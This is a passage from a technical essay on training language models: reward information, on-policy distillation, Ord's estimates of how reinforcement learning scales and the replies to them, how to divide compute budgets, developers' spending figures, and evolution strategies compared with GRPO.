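Ord expects the shortage of information in rewards to limit the breadth of what models learn more than the depth. DeepMind's early Atari agents became superhuman at individual games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that developers never think about, which is why GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised the people who built them. Ord predicts fewer such surprises from reinforcement learning. Millidge also expects it to make models better at the rewarded tasks and no better,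 or slightly worse, at others. The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't test this prediction, because mathematics is one of the subjects developers train on most.

### Getting more from each attempt

Giving partial credit can provide more information per rollout. If a program has to pass ten tests, reporting how many it passed can give up to log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, instead of the one bit available from a pass-or-fail reward. A reward with 32 binary digits could in theory give 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

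Scoring each step can help much more. In the earlier example of a 20-step answer with a 50% chance of getting each step right, only about one attempt in a million succeeds. A single score at the end gives about 0.00002 bits, while each step's score gives one bit. AlphaGo Zero's search similarly provided a training target for every move.

For ordinary reasoning, a stronger model can provide such scores. In on-policy distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's judgement of the student's own writing:

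1. The student writes an attempt.
2. The teacher reads it and computes the probability that it would have given to each token.
3. Each token gets a reward equal to the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. The student updates its parameters as in reinforcement learning, but with a separate reward for every token.

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the reward is −2.3. If the student gave it 45% and the teacher 90%, the reward is +0.7. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave low scores to the phrases where the reasoning went wrong, but did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed from those mistakes.

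Ordinary distillation also gives feedback on every token, but the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. That text doesn't include the situations that the student's own mistakes lead to, so the student doesn't learn how to recover from them.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from a teacher's text, and used only mathematics and programming problems. Figures in brackets are pass@64:

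| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench V5 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% (90.0%) | 42.8% (83.3%) | 42.0% | |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% (90.0%) | 55.5% (83.3%) | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% (93.3%) | 65.5% (86.7%) | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU-hours. Only distillation raised pass@64, which the Qwen team see as a sign that the student could solve more problems than before. But the rise amounts to one extra problem on each 30-problem AIME test. The GPU-hours also leave out the teacher's training, and Qwen3's larger models had themselves been trained with reinforcement learning.

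Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the trained model into a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the trained model's AIME score in fewer than ten steps. Distillation also worked with shorter rollouts and smaller batches, so in total it used about 50 to 100 times less compute than reinforcement learning.

That is a large saving, but much smaller than the bit counts would suggest. *SRPO* (2026) reports 10 to 100 times fewer training steps. It also says that feedback on each of T tokens makes supervision T times denser, and that this "translates directly" into better sample efficiency, which would mean a saving of thousands of times for a rollout of thousands of tokens.

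One reason is that most tokens add little to what the model learns. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that different positions in a rollout can change the model in almost the same way, while other changes reflect accidents of one attempt and don't recur in the next. In *1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* (2026), training on a well-chosen 0.1–1% of tokens sometimes matched or beat training on all of them. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) cut rollouts to a tenth of their usual length without losing performance in mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't stop rollouts that early because it needs a final answer to grade.

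Feedback on every token helps most when the student model almost never succeeds. *ShortOPD* (2026) tested this on models that had lost much of their ability after developers removed parts of their networks to make them smaller. After training on mathematics and programming, the models distilled with feedback on every token averaged 38.9 points with 4 billion parameters and 41.6 with 8 billion. Models trained on pass/fail rewards scored at most 5.4 and 7.7, respectively.

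It is less clear that the student has to write the text itself. In *ShortOPD*, using the teacher's text instead lowered scores by 18 to 20 points. But *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) varied the writer and the loss separately, and found that the loss had a clearer effect on performance than the choice of writer, which didn't always matter much. A loss that penalises the student for missing what the teacher would do worked well with either writer. The loss in the procedure above, which penalises the student for doing what the teacher wouldn't, worked better on the student's own text. The student's own text may also have helped more in *ShortOPD* because the badly damaged models had more of their own mistakes to learn to correct.

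Several developers now use on-policy distillation to combine specialised models into one. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten teachers, each trained for a particular field. The newsletter Interconnects reports that the developers of MAI-Thinking-1 instead trained three specialists with reinforcement learning, combined them by supervised fine-tuning on the specialists' solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning again.

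Distillation requires a teacher model that already has the ability. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that reinforcement learning spends most of its compute searching for a good strategy, and that teaching the strategy to another model is fairly easy. Distillation lets a developer run that search once and copy the result, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed for the first discovery. That could be a serious limit if Ord is right, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, that compute for training with rewards has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from using 100 times more compute at answer time.

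## How reinforcement learning scales and what developers spend on it

Ord's 10,000-fold figure comes from charts that OpenAI published when it launched its first reasoning models. In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord measured the slopes of the lines on those charts and calculated how much more compute further progress would take. He reissued the essay a month later as a paper with some extra evidence.

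### Slopes from OpenAI's charts

OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 included two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME. One plots accuracy against the compute for reinforcement learning. The other plots it against inference compute, which is what the finished model uses to answer questions. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover a hundredfold increase, and in both graphs the points lie close to a straight line. Ord reasons as follows:

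1. With 100 times more inference compute, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase.
2. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to about 66%, or roughly 16 points for each tenfold increase. This slope is about half as steep.
3. At half the slope, the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes four of them, a factor of 10,000, instead of two.

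By this rule, ten times more reinforcement learning is worth about three times more inference, since three is roughly the square root of ten.

The readings in step 2 give a factor of about 4,300, so 10,000 is a round number. A chart from the launch of o3 comes closer to 10,000, with accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's charts also show o1 using about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, as the rule predicts for a model with a tenth of the training. Ord finds the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5, but this supports the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, which he assumes.

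He then compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute than the last. Two earlier estimates, one from a study of board games, suggest that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes about 1,000 times more inference. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, six instead of three, so a gain the size of one GPT generation would take a million times more reinforcement learning.

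This last step is the weakest because it combines slopes from a single mathematics competition with an exchange rate from other systems, whereas each GPT generation improved models at almost everything.

### Why the early increases were cheap

If reinforcement learning scales this badly, it may seem odd that developers got so much out of it in 2024 and 2025. Ord's explanation is that they started from almost nothing. A developer pays for pretraining and reinforcement learning together, so multiplying a very small part of the bill by ten barely changes the total:

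| Reinforcement learning compute, as a share of pretraining | Total, with pretraining as 1 | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

On a straight line like OpenAI's, every row brings the same gain in accuracy. The first two increases take little compute for that gain, which makes them especially attractive to a company that would otherwise have to let its model think three times longer for every customer. Once the two stages use equal amounts of compute, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten.

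Ord estimated that by November 2025 the compute used for reinforcement learning had already grown about a million-fold, which had at most doubled the total compute for training a model. Another million-fold increase would multiply that total by about half a million, which he rounds up to a million. For xAI's Grok 4, which was trained on 200,000 GPUs, he compares this to replacing every GPU with five data centres the size of the original.

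The October essay said cheap scaling could still bring one more jump in reasoning ability, and the November paper said it could bring "another jump or two". AI progress did not slow in 2026, although pretraining also improved faster that year.

### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that more inference often seems a better use of compute than more reinforcement learning for tasks that a model can already do with enough thinking. But it calls the evidence on scaling thin, because Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts whose axes had no numbers. The November paper partly addresses this with a version of the o1 chart that has relative numbers on its axes and confirms the hundredfold range. That chart still has few points, and the training curves are all for AIME.

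Epoch AI also argues that better algorithms can make the slope steeper. In one set of experiments, a training recipe called ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost, so there was probably room for improvement.

Ord's conclusion is very sensitive to the slope, because the slope determines an exponent. If better methods doubled the slope, reinforcement learning would scale as well as inference does on his charts. The increase in reinforcement learning compute needed to match the gain from one GPT generation would fall from a million-fold to a thousand-fold.

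Another disagreement is about how long the gains will stay expensive to use. Ord thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. In his comparison of two Claude models, the reasoning model's answers were about 30 times longer, and most of its advantage came from that length. Developers pay for training once, but they pay for long answers every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI replies that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. After allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI concedes that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, since small distilled models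 do especially well on them.

A commenter on Ord's essay found a gap in the explanation. Ord had linked the poor scaling to how little information a reward carries compared with text. Suppose a model's score is a + b · log₁₀ C, where C is compute, and that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute for the same effect. The score becomes

a + b · log₁₀(C / 10,000) = (a − 4b) + b · log₁₀ C

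The whole line moves down by 4b, but its slope is still b. A constant handicap makes reinforcement learning expensive to start with, but each tenfold increase still brings the same gain. The line would be flatter only if the handicap grew during training.

Ord agreed, and they discussed what could make the compute per step grow, such as longer rollouts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, without first showing it worked examples. During reinforcement learning, its average answer grew fairly steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If the compute per step grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundred times more compute then allows only ten times more steps, which halves the slope.

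Overfitting to a limited set of problems could also flatten the line. Developers can fix that by buying more problems, and they have more reason to as compute gets expensive. The commenter guessed that matching 100 times more pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, rather than a million times more.

### ScaleRL

The experiments behind ScaleRL are the largest public study of how reinforcement learning scales. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on them, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. They held back 1,000 of their 53,000 problems and tested the model on these every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the average pass rate R:

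R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling that the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the climb is. Take an invented run that starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the halfway point after 5,000 GPU-hours:

| GPU-hours | Pass rate if B = 1 | Pass rate if B = 2 |
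|---|---|---|
| 500 | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| 5,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 50,000 | 56.4% | 59.6% |
| 500,000 | 59.6% | 60.0% |

With B = 1, the tenfold increase from 5,000 to 50,000 hours adds about 16 points, but the next tenfold increase adds only 3. The slope of such a curve therefore depends on where it is measured. Ord says his straight lines are presumably the middle of an S-curve.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely matched the results up to 100,000 hours. The same method worked for a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, where a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours predicted the results up to 45,000. When Khatri and colleagues repeated a run three times, the ceilings varied by about 2 percentage points either way.

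They also changed parts of the method one at a time to see which of them moved the ceiling and which only changed how fast the model approached it:

| Change | Effect on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer | Ceiling rose from 52% to 61% |
| A newer loss (CISPO or GSPO) in place of a popular variant of GRPO's | Much higher ceiling |
| A limit of 32,000 tokens per attempt in place of 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
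| More problems in each training step | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Generating new attempts without pausing for each update | Faster, with almost the same ceiling |
| A different way of normalising rewards | Little difference |

The arithmetic matters because one program generates the attempts and another trains the model on them. Small rounding differences cause the two programs to compute different probabilities for the same token, and the training rule is sensitive to that mismatch.

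Dropping problems once the model solves them at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling in its own test, but the paper's abstract lists the choice of problems among the things that mainly affect speed. A second round of experiments may partly explain this discrepancy. Khatri and colleagues started from the finished recipe and removed one ingredient at a time, and most of these runs ended near the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Going back to the older loss, for example, cut the steepness from 2.01 to 1.77 and left the ceiling about the same. Several of the ingredients seem to fix overlapping problems, so a recipe can do without any one of them.

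These results support Epoch AI's point that future models won't necessarily get the same return on reinforcement learning compute as o1 and o3. Model size also mattered a lot. Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, which suggests that pretraining offers some of the best ways to improve the returns from reinforcement learning.

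The ceiling applies only to one model training repeatedly on one set of problems. A developer who adds harder problems or starts from a better model gets a new curve. The accurate predictions were for problems from the same collection as the training data, and Khatri and colleagues leave open how well the predictions carry over to other tasks.

### Straight lines and plateaus

Some developers report no plateau. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports steady gains "over many thousands of steps", with scores rising in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows the same pattern for pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems, and reports that performance also improved smoothly on tasks the model had not trained on.

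This is good news about stability, but it doesn't contradict Ord. When a score grows with the logarithm of training, each equal gain takes ten times as much training, as Ord's charts also show. He and the developers disagree about whether the line is steep enough to justify more training. Meta's graphs can't settle this because they measure training in steps, without a compute total, and a step can use more compute as the rollouts get longer.

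A straight line over a limited range may also be the early part of a sigmoid. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and could hardly tell them apart. They then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the GPU-hours. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, but the run that also included programming problems levelled off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores.

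Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less reliable for programming and planning. Cheng and colleagues also show that both formulas approximate the same learning process over a limited range, using a simplified model where training mostly changes which strategy a network uses. A good fit to early training is therefore weak evidence about what another hundredfold increase would do.

### Dividing a budget between the two stages

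Even if reinforcement learning scales as badly as Ord thinks, it doesn't follow that developers should spend little on it. Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining adds p points to a model's score, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds g points, whatever the developer does in the other stage. If a share s of a fixed budget C goes to reinforcement learning, the score is

constant + p · log₁₀((1 − s)C) + g · log₁₀(sC)

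This is highest when s = g / (p + g). On Ord's estimate, a hundredfold increase in pretraining has the same effect as a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning, so p is three times g and the best share is 25%. On the commenter's guess, it is 33% to 40%. In this simple model, the best share does not depend on the size of the budget.

Real training stages do affect each other, and measuring how is expensive. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to make it affordable. They pretrained small language models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles, with a reward only if every move was right. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt followed

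R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL the compute used for reinforcement learning and C_ref a fixed reference amount of that compute. In this formula, a lower pretraining loss means a better score at C_ref, and more pretraining tokens make the slope g steeper, so each tenfold increase in C_RL brings a bigger gain.

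According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1 and o3 on the same base model, GPT-4o, so Ord's charts show the slope for only one level of pretraining. If the chess result holds for large models, the same reinforcement learning on a better base model would give a steeper slope than the one in his charts.

With small compute budgets, the best results came from using nearly all the compute for pretraining. As budgets grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters. Shen and colleagues used their formula to predict the best share for other model sizes, and got about 20% for 50 million parameters and 28% for 680 million.

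Those shares are for pass@1. For pass@16, extra pretraining was often the better choice, and reinforcement learning hardly improved the score in the larger models. A developer who wants a model to find rare solutions should therefore put a larger share into pretraining than one who wants reliable first answers.

Shen and colleagues also pretrained a billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and found that checkpoints with more pretraining again improved faster under reinforcement learning. This makes the result more believable outside chess, though the model is tiny by current standards. The shares are measured in arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning uses chips less fully than pretraining does, so its share of the cost would be larger.

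Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about what happens as budgets grow in their theoretical study, *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*. They replace the language model with a model simple enough to analyse with equations. Pretraining finds the useful directions in the data, and a single-layer network then learns to make a series of yes-or-no decisions. Supervised fine-tuning gives the network an answer for every decision, though some answers are wrong. Reinforcement learning gives it a reward only if every decision in the series is right.

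If a network gets each decision right half the time and is rewarded only when six in a row are right, it succeeds on average once in 64 attempts. Learning from rewards therefore starts with a long period of little progress, which a small amount of supervised fine-tuning shortens. Patel and colleagues saw the same effect in a billion-parameter model learning school mathematics.

When all three stages were optimised together, pretraining took the largest share of the budget. The share for reinforcement learning first rose and then fell as the budget grew. Reinforcement learning was more worthwhile when the supervised examples contained more mistakes, because its rewards are always correct in this model.

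The two studies may disagree because they treat supervised fine-tuning differently. Shen and colleagues kept that stage fixed, while in the theoretical model it competes with reinforcement learning for compute, and more of it improves reinforcement learning's eventual result. The theoretical model also assumes that an episode of fine-tuning uses as much compute as an episode of reinforcement learning. In a language model, generating an attempt takes extra compute, and good demonstrations can be expensive to buy. The exact shares are therefore of little use to a developer, but cheap, accurate demonstrations would plausibly reduce the best share of compute for reinforcement learning.

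Within reinforcement learning, developers also choose between trying more problems and making more attempts at each one. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the best number of attempts per problem grows with the sampling budget, then levels off at a point that depends on the model and the problems. Khatri and colleagues found that 8 to 32 attempts per problem worked about equally well when the total number of attempts per step stayed the same, but they thought differences might appear at much larger totals.

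### Spending figures

The most detailed public figures come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the GPU-hours for each stage of training R1's base model. The cost of R1 itself came out in September 2025, when Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put it at $294,000. The evidence for Grok 4 is a bar chart that Ord reproduces from xAI's launch video.

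In the table, "stated" means the developer published the number, and "calculated" means it follows from published numbers by simple arithmetic. Percentages are shares of pretraining compute.

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 2.66 million H800 GPU-hours | 5,000 GPU-hours for all post-training (0.2%) | Stated; percentage calculated |
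| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, January 2025 | Same base model | 100,000 GPU-hours (3.75%) | Stated, as Khatri and colleagues report it |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Same base model | $294,000, or about 147,000 GPU-hours (5.5%), including some fine-tuning | Dollars stated; hours calculated at $2 each |
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | About 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10 times as much as o1 | Pretraining estimated by outsiders; ratio stated |
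| Grok 4, July 2025 | Not in the chart as a number | About equal to pretraining | Read off xAI's chart |
| ScaleRL's longest run, October 2025 | Not part of the study | 100,000 GB200 GPU-hours | Measured |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Over 10 times less than Llama 4 Maverick for equal ability | Given in steps only | Stated |
| MAI-Thinking-1, June 2026 | 33.6 trillion tokens, or about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Many thousands of steps | Tokens and steps stated; FLOP calculated |

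R1-Zero's reinforcement learning amounted to 3.75% of its pretraining, so it could have grown tenfold while raising the total by only about a third. Half a year later, the same growth in Grok 4's reinforcement learning would have raised the total by much more, if xAI's chart is accurate. The chart may count GPU-hours, in which case Grok 4's reinforcement learning did less arithmetic than its pretraining, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently.

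The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* points out that this figure leaves out the base model. Estimates for the base model range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. DeepSeek's stated GPU-hours for it come to about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, but that covers only the final run. The $294,000 also isn't all for reinforcement learning, because *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two rounds of supervised fine-tuning as well.

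V3's tiny post-training figure leaves out the expense of training DeepSeek's R1 series. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason by distilling from those models, so much of the search for good reasoning had already happened in their training. Any developer that distils from a reasoning model can report very little reinforcement learning of its own.

All of these figures describe finished training runs, but most research computing goes to other work. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development computing in 2024. Their estimates for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, over roughly the following year, are 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Similarly, the longest run in the ScaleRL study used at most a quarter of the study's GPU-hours.

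## What evolutionary methods cost on today's models

Researchers use "evolutionary" for two kinds of search. Evolution strategies vary a model's parameters, so they are an alternative to reinforcement learning for training it. Systems such as Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve vary computer programs instead. A language model writes the variations, and the search usually leaves that model unchanged.

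### Why random perturbation looked hopeless for large models

Tim Salimans and colleagues revived evolution strategies in 2017 with small networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Their machines exchanged little more than scores, which let the team use over a thousand processor cores at once and teach a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes. Sarkar and colleagues report that the largest population in that work was 1,440, while Qiu and colleagues report 10,000. Nobody had used the method on networks with more than a few million parameters, and there was a good mathematical reason to expect it to fail on larger ones.

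Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate how far one update moves in each direction. The trainer first normalises the scores as GRPO does. If the score rises steadily along the gradient and is flat in every other direction, the update moves an average distance of α (the step size) along the gradient. In each of the other directions, the random perturbations of n copies don't quite cancel, which leaves an error of about α/√n.

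With 30 copies, that error is only 0.18α. But a model with d parameters has d − 1 of these directions, and their errors add up to a total length of

α · √((d − 1)/n)

With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the model moves about 15,000α sideways, which is 15,000 times further than it moves towards a better score.

Making the sideways movement as small as the useful movement would take about 7 billion copies. If each copy wrote a single 500-token answer, one update would take about 5 × 10²² FLOP, nearly as much as pretraining the 10-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples.

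### Why it works anyway

Most of the sideways movement does no harm. Dailey and colleagues estimate that the sideways movement as a whole reduces the score by about (α²/2n) · tr Q, where tr Q is the total curvature (how sharply the score falls off around the current parameters, summed over all directions). Directions in which the score is flat add nothing to this total. If only 1,000 of the 7 billion directions affected the score, the sideways movement that mattered would be about 6α instead of 15,000α.

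Earlier evidence already suggested that few directions matter in fine-tuning. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) showed that adjusting a small number of combined parameters can work as well as adjusting all of them. The experiment that trained only 13 numbers is an extreme case. *Neural Thickets* (2026) also cites a result that a few directions account for most of the improvement in reward.

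All this depends on pretraining, which has already put the model in a place where small random changes rarely break it.

When Dailey and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles, the model kept improving even though all 30 of its copies scored worse than it did for most of the run.

Their explanation is that random changes to billions of parameters do some general damage. Random vectors in so many dimensions have almost the same length, so the damage is about the same for every copy. The remaining differences in score depend partly on how far each copy happened to move in a useful direction. Suppose the original model scores 80% and two copies score 66% and 62%. The update moves towards the first copy and away from the second, even though both are worse than the original.

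The update is also much shorter than the perturbations, by a factor of about 11 with the settings in this experiment. If damage grows with the square of the distance, as in the mathematical model, the update does about 1/120 as much damage as a perturbation.

Smaller perturbations produced some copies that beat the original, but training made less progress. The copies were so similar that their scores differed mostly by chance.

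More copies help only up to a point. In the Sudoku experiment, the gain from each update stopped growing at about 30 copies. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that larger models need fewer copies. After 300 updates on school mathematics, a model with half a billion parameters had a reward 0.035 lower with 16 copies than with 64, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the difference was 0.003. The simple noise calculation suggests that larger models need more copies, though the largest model in this comparison was small.

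Even 30 copies may be more than some tasks need. Cho and Han (2026) argue in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* that some failures with very small populations come from the way trainers normalise scores. With two copies, the normalised scores are always +1 and −1 unless the copies tie, in which case the model doesn't change. A difference of one lucky answer therefore changes the model as much as a large difference would.

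### One update under each method

Ba and colleagues compared evolution strategies with GRPO at equal compute, using 64 prompts per update. For each prompt, the model wrote 8 answers under GRPO, while 32 copies of the model wrote one answer each under evolution strategies.

A forward pass here means running a whole answer through the model once. By one estimate, each GRPO answer takes the equivalent of four forward passes: one through the model, one through a frozen reference copy, and a backward pass that counts as two. Evolution strategies need only one forward pass per answer.

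| | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per prompt | 8 | 32 |
| Answers per update | 512 | 2,048 |
| Arithmetic per answer, in forward passes | 4 | 1 |
| Arithmetic per update, in forward passes | 2,048 | 2,048 |

For a 10-billion-parameter model writing 1,000-token answers, either update takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. This slightly understates GRPO's compute if GRPO generates its answers first and then runs them through the model again for training, because that adds a fifth forward pass per answer.

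If evolution strategies and reinforcement learning use the same number of answers, evolution strategies need about a quarter of the arithmetic but may take more than a quarter of the time. All their work is generating answers, which uses chips inefficiently. Each copy of the model also has its own weights, so a chip can't process answers from different copies together in the usual way.

Evolution strategies have a clearer advantage in communication between machines. When several machines train a 7-billion-parameter model by backpropagation, they have to combine gradients that take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. With evolution strategies, they can exchange just the 30 scores, because any machine can recreate a perturbation from its random seed.

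### Results against reinforcement learning

Qiu and colleagues reported the first successful use of evolution strategies to train all the parameters of a large language model. They trained seven Qwen and Llama models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on the number game Countdown. Each evolution run had 500 updates, with 30 copies of the model and 200 training problems. They used the same evolution settings for every model, but searched for good settings separately for each reinforcement learning run.

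Perturbing the models' parameters raised accuracy by 36 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for GRPO and 18 for PPO, when each method had the same number of answers scored. The smallest Qwen model went from 0.1% to 14.4%, while reinforcement learning got it no higher than 0.5%. If that result holds up, perturbing parameters can sometimes find a first success that sampling answers doesn't.

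These runs were small. If every copy answered all 200 problems at every update, each run produced 3 million answers. At 500 tokens each, generating them would take a model with 7 billion parameters about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or around 60 hours on one H800 chip at 10% utilisation.

The comparison with GRPO did not hold up when another team repeated it. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same evolution code with a different implementation of GRPO. They trained two small models on four tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Both teams tested these two models on Countdown:

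| Model and team | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Qiu and colleagues | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Abdi and colleagues | 37.6% | 15.2% |

The scores aren't exactly comparable, because Abdi and colleagues report the best validation score of each run. But the two studies differ mostly on GRPO, which scores far higher in the second. The original comparison probably used a weak version of reinforcement learning.

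Evolution strategies still did fairly well, coming within about 4 points of GRPO on every task except Countdown. Both methods peaked after a similar number of updates. Abdi and colleagues call the compute comparable, but they also matched the number of answers, so the count above suggests that GRPO used about four times as much arithmetic for its small lead.

Ba and colleagues removed that difference by matching the arithmetic. They trained three models on school mathematics and tested them on six tasks, then trained a fourth on harder problems and tested it on four sets of competition mathematics. These are the average scores:

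| Model | pass@1: before | GRPO | Evolution | pass@32: before | GRPO | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 42.9% | 41.5% | 80.2% | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 78.6% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7% | 52.9% | 49.9% | 77.4% | 78.0% | 78.9% |

GRPO was better at getting the answer right on the first attempt, and evolution strategies were better at getting it right at least once in 32 attempts. Ba and colleagues say that *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) found the same advantage when a model gets many attempts. But the gains are small, and on the 7-billion-parameter model evolution strategies slightly lowered the first-attempt score. This is some evidence that evolution strategies preserve the variety of a model's answers, but not that they are a cheaper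 way to make a model reliable.

Changes to the method may narrow the gap in reliability. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for problem difficulty and revisits selected problems. Averaged over five base models, this raised accuracy on school mathematics from 72.1% to 73.5%, compared with 73.3% for GRPO. It also took less time and memory than GRPO with LoRA, even though it trained all the parameters.

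Forgetting could make evolution strategies more expensive to use in practice. Abdi and colleagues used them to train a model on Countdown and kept going after its score levelled off at around 200 updates. The model's accuracy on an unrelated common-sense test eventually fell about 10% below its best, while the model trained with GRPO stayed stable. After 500 updates, evolution strategies had moved the parameters about a thousand times further than GRPO had.

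Ba and colleagues also found that parameters moved 41 to 44 times as far as with GRPO, but their models mostly kept their other abilities. They attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a small training set. They could undo most of the smaller parameter changes with little effect on the trained task, which fits the idea that most of the movement is harmless. A developer would still want to test a wide range of abilities before relying on this finding.

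### Letting the copies share their weights

Sarkar and colleagues designed a version called EGGROLL to solve the problem of copies that each have their own weights. It gives every weight matrix M a perturbation that the computer can store as two thin matrices, A and B. In the simplest case, each is a single column of numbers. For an input u, the perturbed layer computes

u(M + σABᵀ)ᵀ = uMᵀ + σ(uB)Aᵀ

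All the copies use M, so the chip can do uMᵀ, which is most of the computation, for all of them together. Only the second part differs between copies, and it takes little computation. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a full perturbation has 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together have 8,192. Each perturbation is very restricted, but the average over many copies can still change the matrix in any direction.

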